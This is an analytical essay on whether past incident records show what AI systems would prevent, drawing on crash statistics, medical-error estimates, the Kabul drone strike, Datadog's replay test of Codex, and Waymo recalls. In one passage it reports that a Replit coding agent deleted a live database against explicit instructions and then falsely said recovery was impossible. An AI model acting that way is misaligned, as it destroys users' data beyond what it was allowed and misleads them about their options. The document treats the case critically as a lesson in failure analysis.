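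Counting every factor also raises the share of crashes linked to speeding. Motor Authority, a car news site, covered the 2008 report under the headline *NHTSA report reveals excessive speed responsible for only 5% of crashes*. The 5% matches the share of crashes in which the critical event was a loss of control from travelling too fast. Mueller and colleagues found speeding in 23%.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and academic institutions, objected to the idea that automated cars would take the risks human drivers take. Its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) argues that developers can program cars never to speed or break other traffic laws. PAVE counts such violations as a factor in 38% of the crashes, and it added these crashes to the first third to get 72%.

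That sum may overstate how many crashes the cars would prevent, because a driver who was speeding may also have made an illegal turn or misjudged a gap, and a law-abiding car could still misjudge the gap. But it also leaves out better vehicle control, where PAVE claimed a "huge advantage" in a blog post quoted in Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*. It also leaves out keeping a safe distance from the car in front, which is also a matter of programming. Some evidence now supports that last point. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did.

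IIHS and PAVE disagree less than the headlines suggested. The IIHS estimate holds only "if automated systems drive too much like people", and PAVE replied that nobody was planning to build such cars. Past crash records cannot settle whether automated cars will drive that way, because that depends on what companies will build and what passengers will accept, such as a car that keeps to the speed limit while everyone else overtakes it. The same 5,000 or so crashes can yield 94%, 72% or 33%, depending on what one assumes about automated cars, which were not involved in any of them.

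### Why investigators settle on people

Crashes are labelled human error partly because people were driving. The last act before a crash is usually something the driver did or failed to do, so classifying crashes by the last failure will usually attribute them to the driver.

Investigators can also reach a finding of human error by elimination. Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies incidents, discusses an aviation accident report that lists the parts of the system that worked, including the air traffic controllers' handling of the flight. The report then describes how the pilots were slow to abandon a landing after they realised they were too low. If investigators assume that a broken component must have caused the accident, and they find that every machine worked, only the crew is left to blame.

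Another factor is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Readers who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Readers who were told that the British had won gave it 57%, although he had asked them to judge from the same passage. When he told other groups that the war had ended differently, they raised their estimates for those endings. In another experiment, people who were asked to answer as if they did not know the ending still favoured it.

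A crash investigator always knows the outcome, so a gap that looked adequate to the driver in the rain will look too small to the investigator afterwards.

Outcome bias is slightly different, in that people judge the quality of a decision by its result even if they know exactly what the odds were. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in 1988 by asking participants to rate decisions in short stories. In one, a doctor decides on heart surgery for a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision as better when the man lived than when he died, though the doctor had known the same things in both versions. Similarly, many drivers overtake too fast in the rain and get home safely, and nobody codes a decision error for them.

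These biases affect what people propose to do next. *They Should Have …*, a chapter of Sidney Dekker's *Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, warns that phrases such as "they failed to" and "if only they had" feel like explanations but describe things that did not happen. *Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999) tested how such "if only" thoughts influence the choice of remedy. Participants read about a lawn mower factory where, after a change to the assembly line, mowers arrived at an uneven pace. Workers began reaching up the line to start on the next mower early. One worker, Paul, lost his balance and knocked a mower onto some delicate instruments.

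First, 54 students rated two remedies, changing the workers and changing the work environment. Only 13% rated changing the workers higher, which makes sense, since any new worker would face the same uneven line. Then 58 management students completed a sentence beginning "If only" before choosing a remedy. Of these students, 47% wrote about Paul's action. Among those who did, 56% then proposed changing the workers' behaviour, compared with 13% of those who wrote about the assembly line.

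The students who wrote about Paul may already have blamed him, so the researchers assigned the topic at random in another experiment. Of the students who had to complete "If only the worker", 24% preferred retraining the workers as the remedy, compared with 12% of those with no sentence to complete and 9% of those who had to complete "If only the assembly line". Thinking of a remedy first had no effect on which "if only" thought students endorsed.

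The effect is modest. Three-quarters of the students did not prefer retraining even after thinking about what the worker could have done differently, and only the difference between the two "if only" groups was statistically significant. The researchers also wrote the story so that fixing the line was the better answer, which it won't always be. Still, the argument from past human error begins with the very similar thought "if only a machine had been driving". A robot in Paul's place would not lose its balance, but the mowers would still arrive at an uneven pace, and somebody would have to design the robot to cope with that.

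### Deaths from medical error

Medicine's counterpart to the 94% figure is the estimated number of deaths from medical error. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical error killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Scientific American's *How Many Die from Medical Mistakes in U.S. Hospitals?* later reported a study's estimate that preventable harm contributed to between 210,000 and 440,000 deaths. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel of Johns Hopkins University estimated 251,454 deaths, which led to headlines such as the Los Angeles Times' *Medical errors are No. 3 cause of death in the U.S* (2016). Shojania and Dixon-Woods replied in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (2016) that the right figure might be about 25,000.

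Makary and Daniel averaged four earlier estimates. Three came from reviews of patient records that found 9, 12 and 14 deaths. The reviews were designed to measure harm from medical care in general and had no stated method for judging whether the harm had caused the death. Shojania and Dixon-Woods give the example of a patient with failing organs who is given an antibiotic he has reacted badly to before, and gets a rash. Giving him the antibiotic was a preventable error, but if he dies a week later, the rash probably did not kill him. The fourth estimate came from HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings, and implied that more than half of all deaths in US hospitals were preventable.

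Shojania and Dixon-Woods based their own figure on studies in which doctors reviewed deaths and judged whether better care could have prevented them. In the largest study, reviewers thought that 3.6% of the deaths had at least an even chance of being avoidable. With about 700,000 hospital deaths a year, that rate gives about 25,000 avoidable deaths a year. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that the larger recent ones mostly put the share between 3% and 6%.

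Suppose a developer expects a diagnostic tool to prevent one in ten deaths from medical error. It would save 25,000 lives a year by Makary and Daniel's figure and 2,500 by the lower estimate. Some of the deaths attributed to medical error may not be evidence that people performed badly. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that a faulty computer program is sometimes to blame for a fatal medical error, so a toll cited as a reason to install software includes some deaths caused by software.

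The lower figure also has a weakness, because it depends on reviewers' judgement, and reviewers often disagree. In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined this using 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. Reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But in almost every case where one reviewer thought an error had caused the death, most of the other reviewers did not, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*.

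The reviewers also estimated the chance that better care would have prevented each death. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* reports that the average estimate across 383 reviews was 12.4%, but a minority of high estimates raised that average. The median was 5%, and about a third of the estimates were zero. After adjusting for this skew and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer concluded that, with better care, only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health.

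A count can hide this disagreement. If every reviewer blames error for 6% of deaths, but each picks different deaths, a study with one reviewer per death will report 6%, even though there might be no death that most reviewers would blame on error.

One of the researchers behind the older, higher estimates defended them in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001). He argued that his own reviewers did not know how large the problem was and so had no reason to favour a high or low number, whereas by the time of Hayward and Hofer's study many doctors wanted the number to be small. Such a preference might explain low ratings in general, but not why reviewers disagreed so much about the same patient.

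Later studies found similar disagreement. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the studies that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reviewed, kappa for whether a death was preventable ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. They calculated that at a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a single death to rely on the verdict for a high-stakes decision. Reviewers agree more on whether care harmed the patient. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found good agreement on that question but only fair agreement on whether the harm was preventable.

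A developer who tests an AI system on "preventable" deaths therefore needs to know how many reviewers labelled each death. If there was only one, a high score could show little more than that the system's output matches that reviewer's judgement.

### The last barrier

Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, interprets the 94% figure for drivers as the share of crashes in which the driver had the last chance to avoid the crash. Read this way, the figure can still help engineers see where a late intervention might work. According to NHTSA, 41% of the crashes that researchers assigned to drivers involved recognition errors such as inattention, so a timely warning or automatic braking might have helped in many of them.

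A late intervention is not necessarily the best one. An hour's work could have cleared the branches in front of the stop sign, and a tyre check could have kept the pickup off the highway until it had new tyres. As Smith points out, automation also shifts some error from the driver to the designer.

A self-driving car replaces the driver as the last barrier, so it faces whatever has already gone wrong. It would still come to the hidden stop sign, and it might still have bald tyres on a wet hill. It could do better than the two women if its map included the sign or it slowed down enough in the rain, but nobody can tell from the critical reason whether it would. The survey, like any record of crashes, also leaves out the times when drivers prevented one.

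## Would the system have prevented the incident?

Step 4 of the argument is that the AI system would have prevented the incidents that began with a human error. This does not follow, even if the record is complete and everyone agrees which incidents those are. To have prevented a past incident, the system would have had to meet five conditions.

1. It would have been in use at that place and time.
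2. It would have had the information it needed before it was too late.
3. Its output would have been right.
4. Somebody or something would have acted on that output in time.
5. The new action would have averted the harm.

People who argue from past incidents mostly discuss the third condition, but any of the others can fail. Lewis and Ilachinski describe military checkpoints where soldiers pointed laser dazzlers at approaching cars to warn the drivers. The lasers were green, and some drivers took the color as a signal to proceed. The soldiers fired on them when they did not stop. The fourth condition failed because drivers misread the warning. A self-driving car meets that condition more easily than an advisory tool does, because its output triggers the brakes directly.

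If each condition holds in 90% of incidents, and the five are independent, then all five hold in about 59% (0.9⁵). So a system that gives the right output in nine out of ten past incidents might have prevented fewer than six in ten. The conditions are probably not independent, since an incident that develops quickly leaves less time both for the system to gather information and for people to respond. The figure could be anywhere from 50%, if no two conditions fail in the same incident, to 90%, if they always fail together.

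### What one case cannot show

Engineers can run the system on a past incident, but they cannot observe what its output would have led to. A language model may also point out a problem in a piece of code on one run and miss it on the next, so a single success does not show that it would have caught the problem at the time.

Researchers can still ask how often, among incidents of some kind, the system would have made the difference. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity that fits this question, the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did occur. Here the supposed cause is working without the system. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states the definition as

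*PN = P(Yₓ′ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)*

Here X = 1 means people worked without the system, Y = 1 means an incident occurred, and Yₓ′ is what would have happened if they had used the system. PN is then the share of past incidents that the system would have prevented.

Nobody can calculate PN from incident rates alone, but the rates do limit it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, derived the tightest possible limits. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), these limits assume nothing about the causal structure beyond consistency with the data. Let *a* be the incident rate without the system and *b* the rate with it, measured for example in a randomised trial. If nobody had the system when the past incidents occurred, the limits simplify to

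*max(0, 1 − b ÷ a) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − b) ÷ a)*

Suppose a trial finds 100 incidents in 10,000 operations without the system and 70 in 10,000 with it. Then *a* is 1% and *b* is 0.7%. The lower limit is 1 − 0.7, or 30%. The upper limit is 100%, as it is whenever the two rates add up to 100% or less. The system might have prevented 30 of the 100 incidents, or all of them, because the results are consistent with each of the following possibilities.

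| | Causes no incidents | Causes some | Causes many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents without the system | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, prevented by the system | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| New incidents caused by the system | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Incidents with the system | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Probability of necessity | 30% | 60% | 100% |

The exact answer is 30% if the system never causes an incident that would not otherwise have happened. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an AI system needs to check if the assumption is true.

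A high PN is therefore not enough to justify deployment. In the invented example at the start, the replay correctly showed that the system would have avoided 60 of 100 incidents, a PN of 60%, but deploying it raised the total to 110. Something similar happened in Afghanistan, where, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, forces gave up warning shots because a few had harmed civilians. Those particular incidents would presumably not have happened without the shots, but the soldiers had lost one of their only ways to warn people, and civilian harm increased overall.

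A company that had run both a replay and a trial could estimate how many incidents the system causes, because a replay counts only the incidents it would have prevented, while a trial measures the net change. If a trustworthy replay showed that the system would have prevented 60 of 100 incidents, but incidents fell by only 30 in the trial, the system must be causing about 30 new ones.

The probability of necessity (PN) can also mislead when an incident has several causes that were each sufficient alone. Suppose a code change contains two bugs, either of which would take down a payment service. An AI reviewer finds one, an engineer fixes it, and the service goes down anyway. The reviewer would get no credit in a replay, even though it and a second tool that found the other bug would together have prevented the outage.

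When an incident requires two failures at once, such as a coding mistake and a broken backup, fixing either would have prevented it, so two products can both be credited with preventing the same incident. Of 100 such incidents, the maker of a code reviewer and the maker of a backup monitor could each truthfully say that their product would have prevented 60. Those figures add up to 120 because at least 20 incidents are counted twice. A company that bought both products could have avoided at most 100.

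### Matching causes to AI functions

One way to judge what AI might have prevented is to match the causes of past incidents to things AI can do. Lewis and Ilachinski did this for civilian harm in war. They started from CNA's earlier analyses of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, and sorted the causes into two main types. In misidentification, forces attack civilians they believe are combatants. In collateral damage, they attack a real military target and harm civilians nearby.

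They then listed nine measures that might reduce the harm, such as waiting longer before firing, recognising the red cross on a hospital, and checking whether anyone has walked into the target area. For each measure, they marked which of four leading causes it addressed and which of 33 classes of AI could support it.

The first part of this work is valuable because a remedy for the wrong cause can fail completely. Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm, but incidents kept rising. They had assumed that civilians were being caught near valid targets. In about half the incidents, the target itself was civilian, so a more accurate weapon or a smaller explosion would not have solved the problem. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% in the first year after commanders used an analysis of actual incidents to introduce new rules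 for air strikes and checkpoints. Because those changes did not involve AI, the result is little evidence of whether AI would work.

The matching itself is much weaker evidence. Lewis and Ilachinski remark that AI can be applied to virtually every area of military activity, "even if only in principle". If analysts can find an AI function for almost any cause, they will almost never conclude that AI would not have helped. This makes it less impressive that CNA's 2023 summary found that AI could at least partly address all 12 of its pathways to harm. Matching mostly concerns the third of the five conditions, and it relies on assuming, without testing any software, that the output would be right.

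Lewis and Ilachinski describe their report as a first step in a field where "details matter greatly". They warn readers not to attach deeper meaning to a companion table that links types of AI to stages of military planning. They also tried their list on a recent incident, and call this a validating step.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the US evacuation of Kabul, a US drone destroyed a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard near the airport. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans there. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the strike cell, the team that directed the drone, was based in Qatar. The team had followed the car for about eight hours because it believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.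 The missile killed him, two other men and seven children.

Lewis and Ilachinski wrote about the strike while the military was still investigating it. They suggested that software could have alerted the team to civilians moving into the area and automatically paused the attack. It could also have compiled a fuller picture of civilian activity, including the aid organisation's premises that Ahmadi had visited. They say only that the alert "may have given decision-makers additional time" to examine the area.

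The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, later reviewed the strike. His report is classified, but a public summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), lists two misjudgements. The team was wrong about the car and its driver, and about who else was in the target area. An AI system would have needed different information to correct each one.

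Said told reporters that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch but was "100% not obvious" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Nobody on the team noticed the child at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a blurry shorter figure beside a taller one about two and a half minutes before the explosion. So the information about at least one child was probably available in time.

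Lewis had earlier thought otherwise. In Just Security's *Hidden Negligence*, published soon after Said's briefing, he wrote that the family had apparently been outside the frame, in which case software analyzing that video could not have found them. Relatives also told the New York Times that several people were fatally wounded in rooms beside the courtyard, so the software would have missed them even if it had spotted everyone in the courtyard itself.

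The third condition is harder to meet than it may seem. The team already knew that there were people in the courtyard. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that the team thought a man who opened and closed the gate was part of the plot. A "person detected" alert would have given the team no new information. The software would have had to recognise a child from above, in footage so poor that Savage and colleagues could not judge the height of most figures. It could instead have flagged every unidentified person, but then it would go off before nearly every strike in a city, and operators might learn to ignore it.

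Two minutes is long enough to hold fire if the warning reaches the strike team. The CIA was watching the car with its own drone and saw signs of children, but its warning came just after the launch, seconds before the missile hit, according to Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*. An alert on the strike team's own screen would have avoided that delay. But the team would still have had to believe the alert after eight hours of growing suspicion, when they were worried about losing the car. An automatic pause, which Lewis and Ilachinski also proposed, would have depended less on their judgement.

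The two errors differ on the fifth condition. A pause would not have shown that Ahmadi was innocent. If the team still believed he was carrying a bomb, it might have waited for the children to leave and then killed him and the other two men. An alert about the children could have saved everyone only if the delay also led somebody to question the target.

Correcting the mistake about the driver could have saved all ten people, and there were eight hours to do it. The error began when Ahmadi stopped at his boss's home, which the military mistook for an Islamic State compound. Analysts then interpreted a laptop bag as a bomb and water containers as explosives. Lewis argues that the location of the aid organisation's office should have been available in the systems the military uses to avoid hitting humanitarian sites. But commanders did not know that one of the car's stops was the organisation's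 headquarters, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. At the time, they were receiving intelligence that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies.

A system with the office's location would have had one strong piece of evidence that Ahmadi was harmless. It would also have had the same false report about the first building and intelligence about a white Corolla. According to Said, the intelligence could suggest that this was the right car, but could also be read as benign. Nobody knows which reading an AI system would have given, or with how much confidence.

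A fair test of the system would have to include the car used in a real attack as well as Ahmadi's. Calling Ahmadi's car harmless would not be enough, because Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, and software that cleared every white Corolla would nearly always be right. The threat was real, however. The next day, attackers launched rockets at the airport from a car that Times journalists identified as a white Toyota. Khan reports that this attack took place about 200 metres from the building where the surveillance of Ahmadi had begun.

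Any benefit from AI would also have to be compared with simpler measures. Lewis notes that drone crews in Afghanistan had once solved the problem of unseen civilians by zooming out just before firing, or by having someone else watch from another angle. Said also recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes, including a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation. If a wider camera view would have revealed the children, the software's benefit is limited to cases that the wider view would have missed.

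The strike is therefore a good reason to develop and test a child detector, and an even better reason to give targeting teams accurate data on aid organisations. It does not show that either would have prevented the deaths. Said warned against judging the team too harshly in hindsight. According to Vergun's *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*, Said had weeks to study the same data that the team had to analyse in hours.

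More than a decade earlier, the roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a bolder argument based on human failings in war. He cited a US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He reasoned that autonomous weapons might eventually behave more ethically than people because they would not act out of fear, anger or revenge. Even if he is right about deliberate abuse, the absence of those motives would not help in a case like Kabul, where Said found no violation of the law of war and the people involved sincerely believed that they were stopping an attack. A machine that made the same misidentification could have fired too. Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors and to combine information faster, which is more relevant to misidentification than a lack of anger.

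### Replaying old code changes

A replay test is more direct than matching because engineers run an actual system on the reconstructed inputs of a past incident. Examples include Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes and Datadog's test of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on old code changes that had contributed to incidents.

All of those changes had passed code review before release. OpenAI reports that the engineers who owned the incidents thought Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than 10 cases, roughly 22% of those examined. It also reports that no other tool Datadog evaluated did as well.

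OpenAI does not give the total, but those two numbers imply roughly 50 incidents. If the count was 11 out of 50, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 35%. That range accounts only for chance variation in a small sample. It would be correct if the incidents were randomly selected and the engineers judged them all accurately, but OpenAI's account does not establish either.

The test directly showed what Codex wrote, which makes it better evidence than a table of possible AI functions. But the engineers had to imagine whether a reviewer would have read the comment, understood it and changed the code, and whether the new code would have worked. There is some reason for doubt, since Datadog's engineers had often ignored earlier AI review tools because the suggestions were shallow or noisy. They liked Codex better, and more than 1,000 of them were using it regularly by January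 2026. This suggests that they read its comments, but it doesn't show how often they act on the important ones.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. Engineers rated Codex's comments with a thumbs up or down during a pilot on one of Datadog's largest code repositories, so the data may exist, but OpenAI did not publish the totals.

Another difficulty is that the human reviewers scored zero on this test by design, because Datadog chose only changes that they had approved. OpenAI treats the result as evidence that Codex complements human judgement by surfacing risks that reviewers had not seen, but a second human reviewer might have seen them too. Suppose, to take an extreme case, that reviewers catch 80% of dangerous changes and miss the rest purely by chance. Of 250 dangerous changes, they would let 50 through. Equally good reviewers who had not seen those 50 before would catch 40 of them,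 or 80%, far more than Codex's 22%. At the other extreme, if no human reviewer could ever catch the 50, the second group would find none, and 22% would be impressive. Datadog could have found out which case is closer to the truth by giving the same changes to fresh reviewers.

### How hindsight leaks into a test

A replay should give the system only information that would have been available to it before the incident. Later information can leak in through the training data, the choice of cases and the people who judge the results.

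A model may have learned about the incident during training. If a company published an account of an outage or released the corrected code, a model trained later could recognise the problem in the original change. The risk is smaller for private code, but OpenAI does not say when Datadog's incidents occurred or whether Codex had seen any of the fixes. The reconstructed files can also reveal the bug. Engineers often add an automated test after an outage to stop the same bug from returning. OpenAI says that Codex can run code and tests while reviewing, so if the reconstruction accidentally included that new test, Codex could run it and see it fail. To prevent both problems, testers can use incidents from after the model's training data ends and restore every file to the version that existed before the change.

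A subtler problem is that people can replay an incident only if they know what to reconstruct. Datadog looked at changes that had contributed to incidents, so somebody had already traced each incident to a particular piece of code. The sample would not include outages with no clear origin or with a cause outside the code, and a code reviewer might not have helped with those. If half of a company's incidents came from code changes and the tool would have prevented 22% of those, it would have prevented 11% of all incidents. Testers may also be tempted to drop cases that are awkward to reconstruct. They can guard against this by deciding in advance which cases to include, such as every serious incident from a given six months.

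The engineers who evaluated Codex's comments owned the incidents and knew exactly what had gone wrong, so hindsight bias would make it hard for them to imagine not knowing. Suppose Codex had written that a change might affect another service and needed more tests. An engineer who had spent a night repairing that service would see a precise warning, but a busy reviewer reading the comment before the incident might think it could apply to any change.

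Blinding the judges would help. Datadog could mix the 50 bad changes with 50 similar ones that caused no trouble, show the comments to engineers who did not know which were which, and ask whether they would hold each change back. The comments would be useful if the engineers held back 11 of the bad changes and 1 of the harmless ones, but would be little help in telling the two groups apart if they held back 11 and 9. OpenAI does not mention any blinding.

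These leaks would generally make a system look better than it is. The size of the effect is unknown, and Datadog's true figure could be 22% or higher, since some engineers might underestimate how seriously they would have taken a comment. But the result comes from a customer story published by the company that sells the product, and Datadog could have avoided most of these problems with little effort. The result is reasonable evidence that Codex can find some dangerous changes that reviewers miss, but not a reliable estimate of how many incidents it would prevent.

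### An objection to asking the question at all

Some incident analysts think it is a mistake to ask what would have prevented an incident. Surfing Complexity's *The problem with counterfactuals*, a blog post about software failures, argues that "if only they had" statements are comforting but explain nothing. Suppose a team has learned to ignore its email alerts because 90% of them require no action. Someone who concludes only that the team should have paid attention will never find that out. The post says counterfactuals would be useful only if we could change the past, and it advises asking instead how people's actions made sense to them at the time.

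That conclusion goes too far. An analyst who discovers that most alerts are useless will presumably recommend fewer of them. That recommendation makes sense only if the team would respond better with fewer alerts, which is a counterfactual. Choosing between preventive measures requires comparing what would happen with each. Lewis uses counterfactuals this way when he proposes that drone crews zoom out before firing.

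The objection is still a good one against careless counterfactuals, because an explanation of why people acted as they did is often the best evidence on the fourth condition. If a team ignores its email alerts because most are useless, an AI system that sends warnings to the same inbox will probably not prevent the next incident, however accurate it is. A replay that scores only the warnings would still count that incident as prevented.

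## New failures that past records cannot show

Incident records made before an AI system was running cannot include the system's own failures, and a developer who leaves these out of a forecast in effect assumes there will be none. There are three main kinds. The system can make errors that people rarely make. Every copy of it can repeat the same error, whereas a thousand people would make a variety of errors. People can also adapt to the system or attack it. Waymo's recalls are a good example of how such failures are discovered, because US law requires the company to describe them.

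### A year of Waymo recalls

Waymo owns its cars and can recall them by changing their software or restricting where they drive. It filed five recalls in the year to November 2026.

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
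| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software by 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Freeway trips suspended, final fix pending |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped at police hand signals | New software by 6 November 2026 |

Waymo explained the school bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

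Waymo said it believed the new software made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It refused a request from the school district in Austin, Texas, to keep the cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district had reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

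NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 of the cars on 6 November 2026, the date given in International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

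The later incidents show that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Waymo dated the first known incident to 22 September 2025 and finished the update eight weeks later, whereas NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the update. If there had been 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 60%. The fix would look less effective if nearly all the later incidents happened before March, as Waymo's reply might suggest.

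The freeway problem also returned after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars driving past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026 and between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco in May. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated them and began returning them in late June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide.

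Waymo called the circumstances of the closed-lane incidents unusual and reported no collisions or injuries from them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). But the hand-signal recall followed a collision, in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo also says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do, which could be true even if every one of these recalls was necessary.

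### Familiar failures with new causes

Some of these failures also happen without AI. Austin's school district reported thousands of illegal school bus passings in one school year, and officials there say people were driving in the vast majority of cases, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). On 12 January 2026, six vehicles passed the same stopped bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) identifies one of them as a Waymo, which had been the first vehicle to stop and drove on only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

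Passing a school bus is a familiar failure, but Waymo found a new cause in 2025. Its software had classified the car as being in the bus's way, which is rarely why human drivers pass one.

When an AI system makes a mistake that people also make, researchers can compare how often each makes it, whatever the cause. Nobody has published a reliable comparison for Waymo's school bus violations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, roughly estimates that Waymo's violation rate is perhaps ten times the human rate, but he doesn't show his calculation. Waymo says that its cars do better than people.

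The thousands of human violations cannot settle the dispute without data on how often Waymos and human drivers meet stopped buses. Suppose cameras caught 5,000 human drivers and 20 Waymos, so Waymo accounted for 0.4% of violations. If its cars made up 0.04% of the traffic meeting stopped buses, they were ten times as likely as other vehicles to break the law. If they made up 1%, they were less than half as likely. Austin could probably work out the actual share, because its bus cameras record both human drivers and Waymos.

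The remedy still depends on the cause. According to Koopman, only 2% of drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again, so fines may work well on people. A fine cannot correct a software error, and Waymo had to find out why its software was misjudging buses.

Software companies have also had failures that combine old and new problems. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, even though he had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin restored the data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible.

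In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, also deleted a live database while trying to fix another problem, and the company published a detailed account. A developer who read that account before 2025 could have foreseen that an agent might delete a database and limited its access. The developer would have found it much harder to foresee that the agent would also give false advice about the recovery. Engineers can thus use incident records to anticipate some failures by AI systems, provided that they read the records as lists of things that can go wrong and not only as lists of human mistakes.

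### Errors that people rarely make

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her as well, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began moving the car out of traffic for safety. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, for about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise later hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

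Drivers fleeing a crash have dragged people, but a sober driver who has stopped and means to help would almost never do so. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible. A replay of old pedestrian crashes could easily have missed the fault, because testers checking whether a car would have avoided a collision have little reason to continue the simulation after the impact.

A milder example is a Waymo that tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police officers weave slowly across a freeway with their lights on to hold back traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls being confused by the same manoeuvre as a newcomer to California, but using common sense to slow down and stay behind the police. This kind of human rescue is so ordinary that no crash record would mention it.

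Several of these faults came from features that engineers had added for good reasons. One was meant to make Cruise's car clear the road, and another to keep Waymo's cars from blocking a bus. In the May construction incidents, Waymo found that its software had sometimes given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Engineers can test each feature against the problem it is meant to solve and still miss what happens when two features conflict.

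### One error in every copy

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Seven human drivers might also have done so on one day, but their mistakes would have been more or less independent, whereas the Waymos were running the same system.

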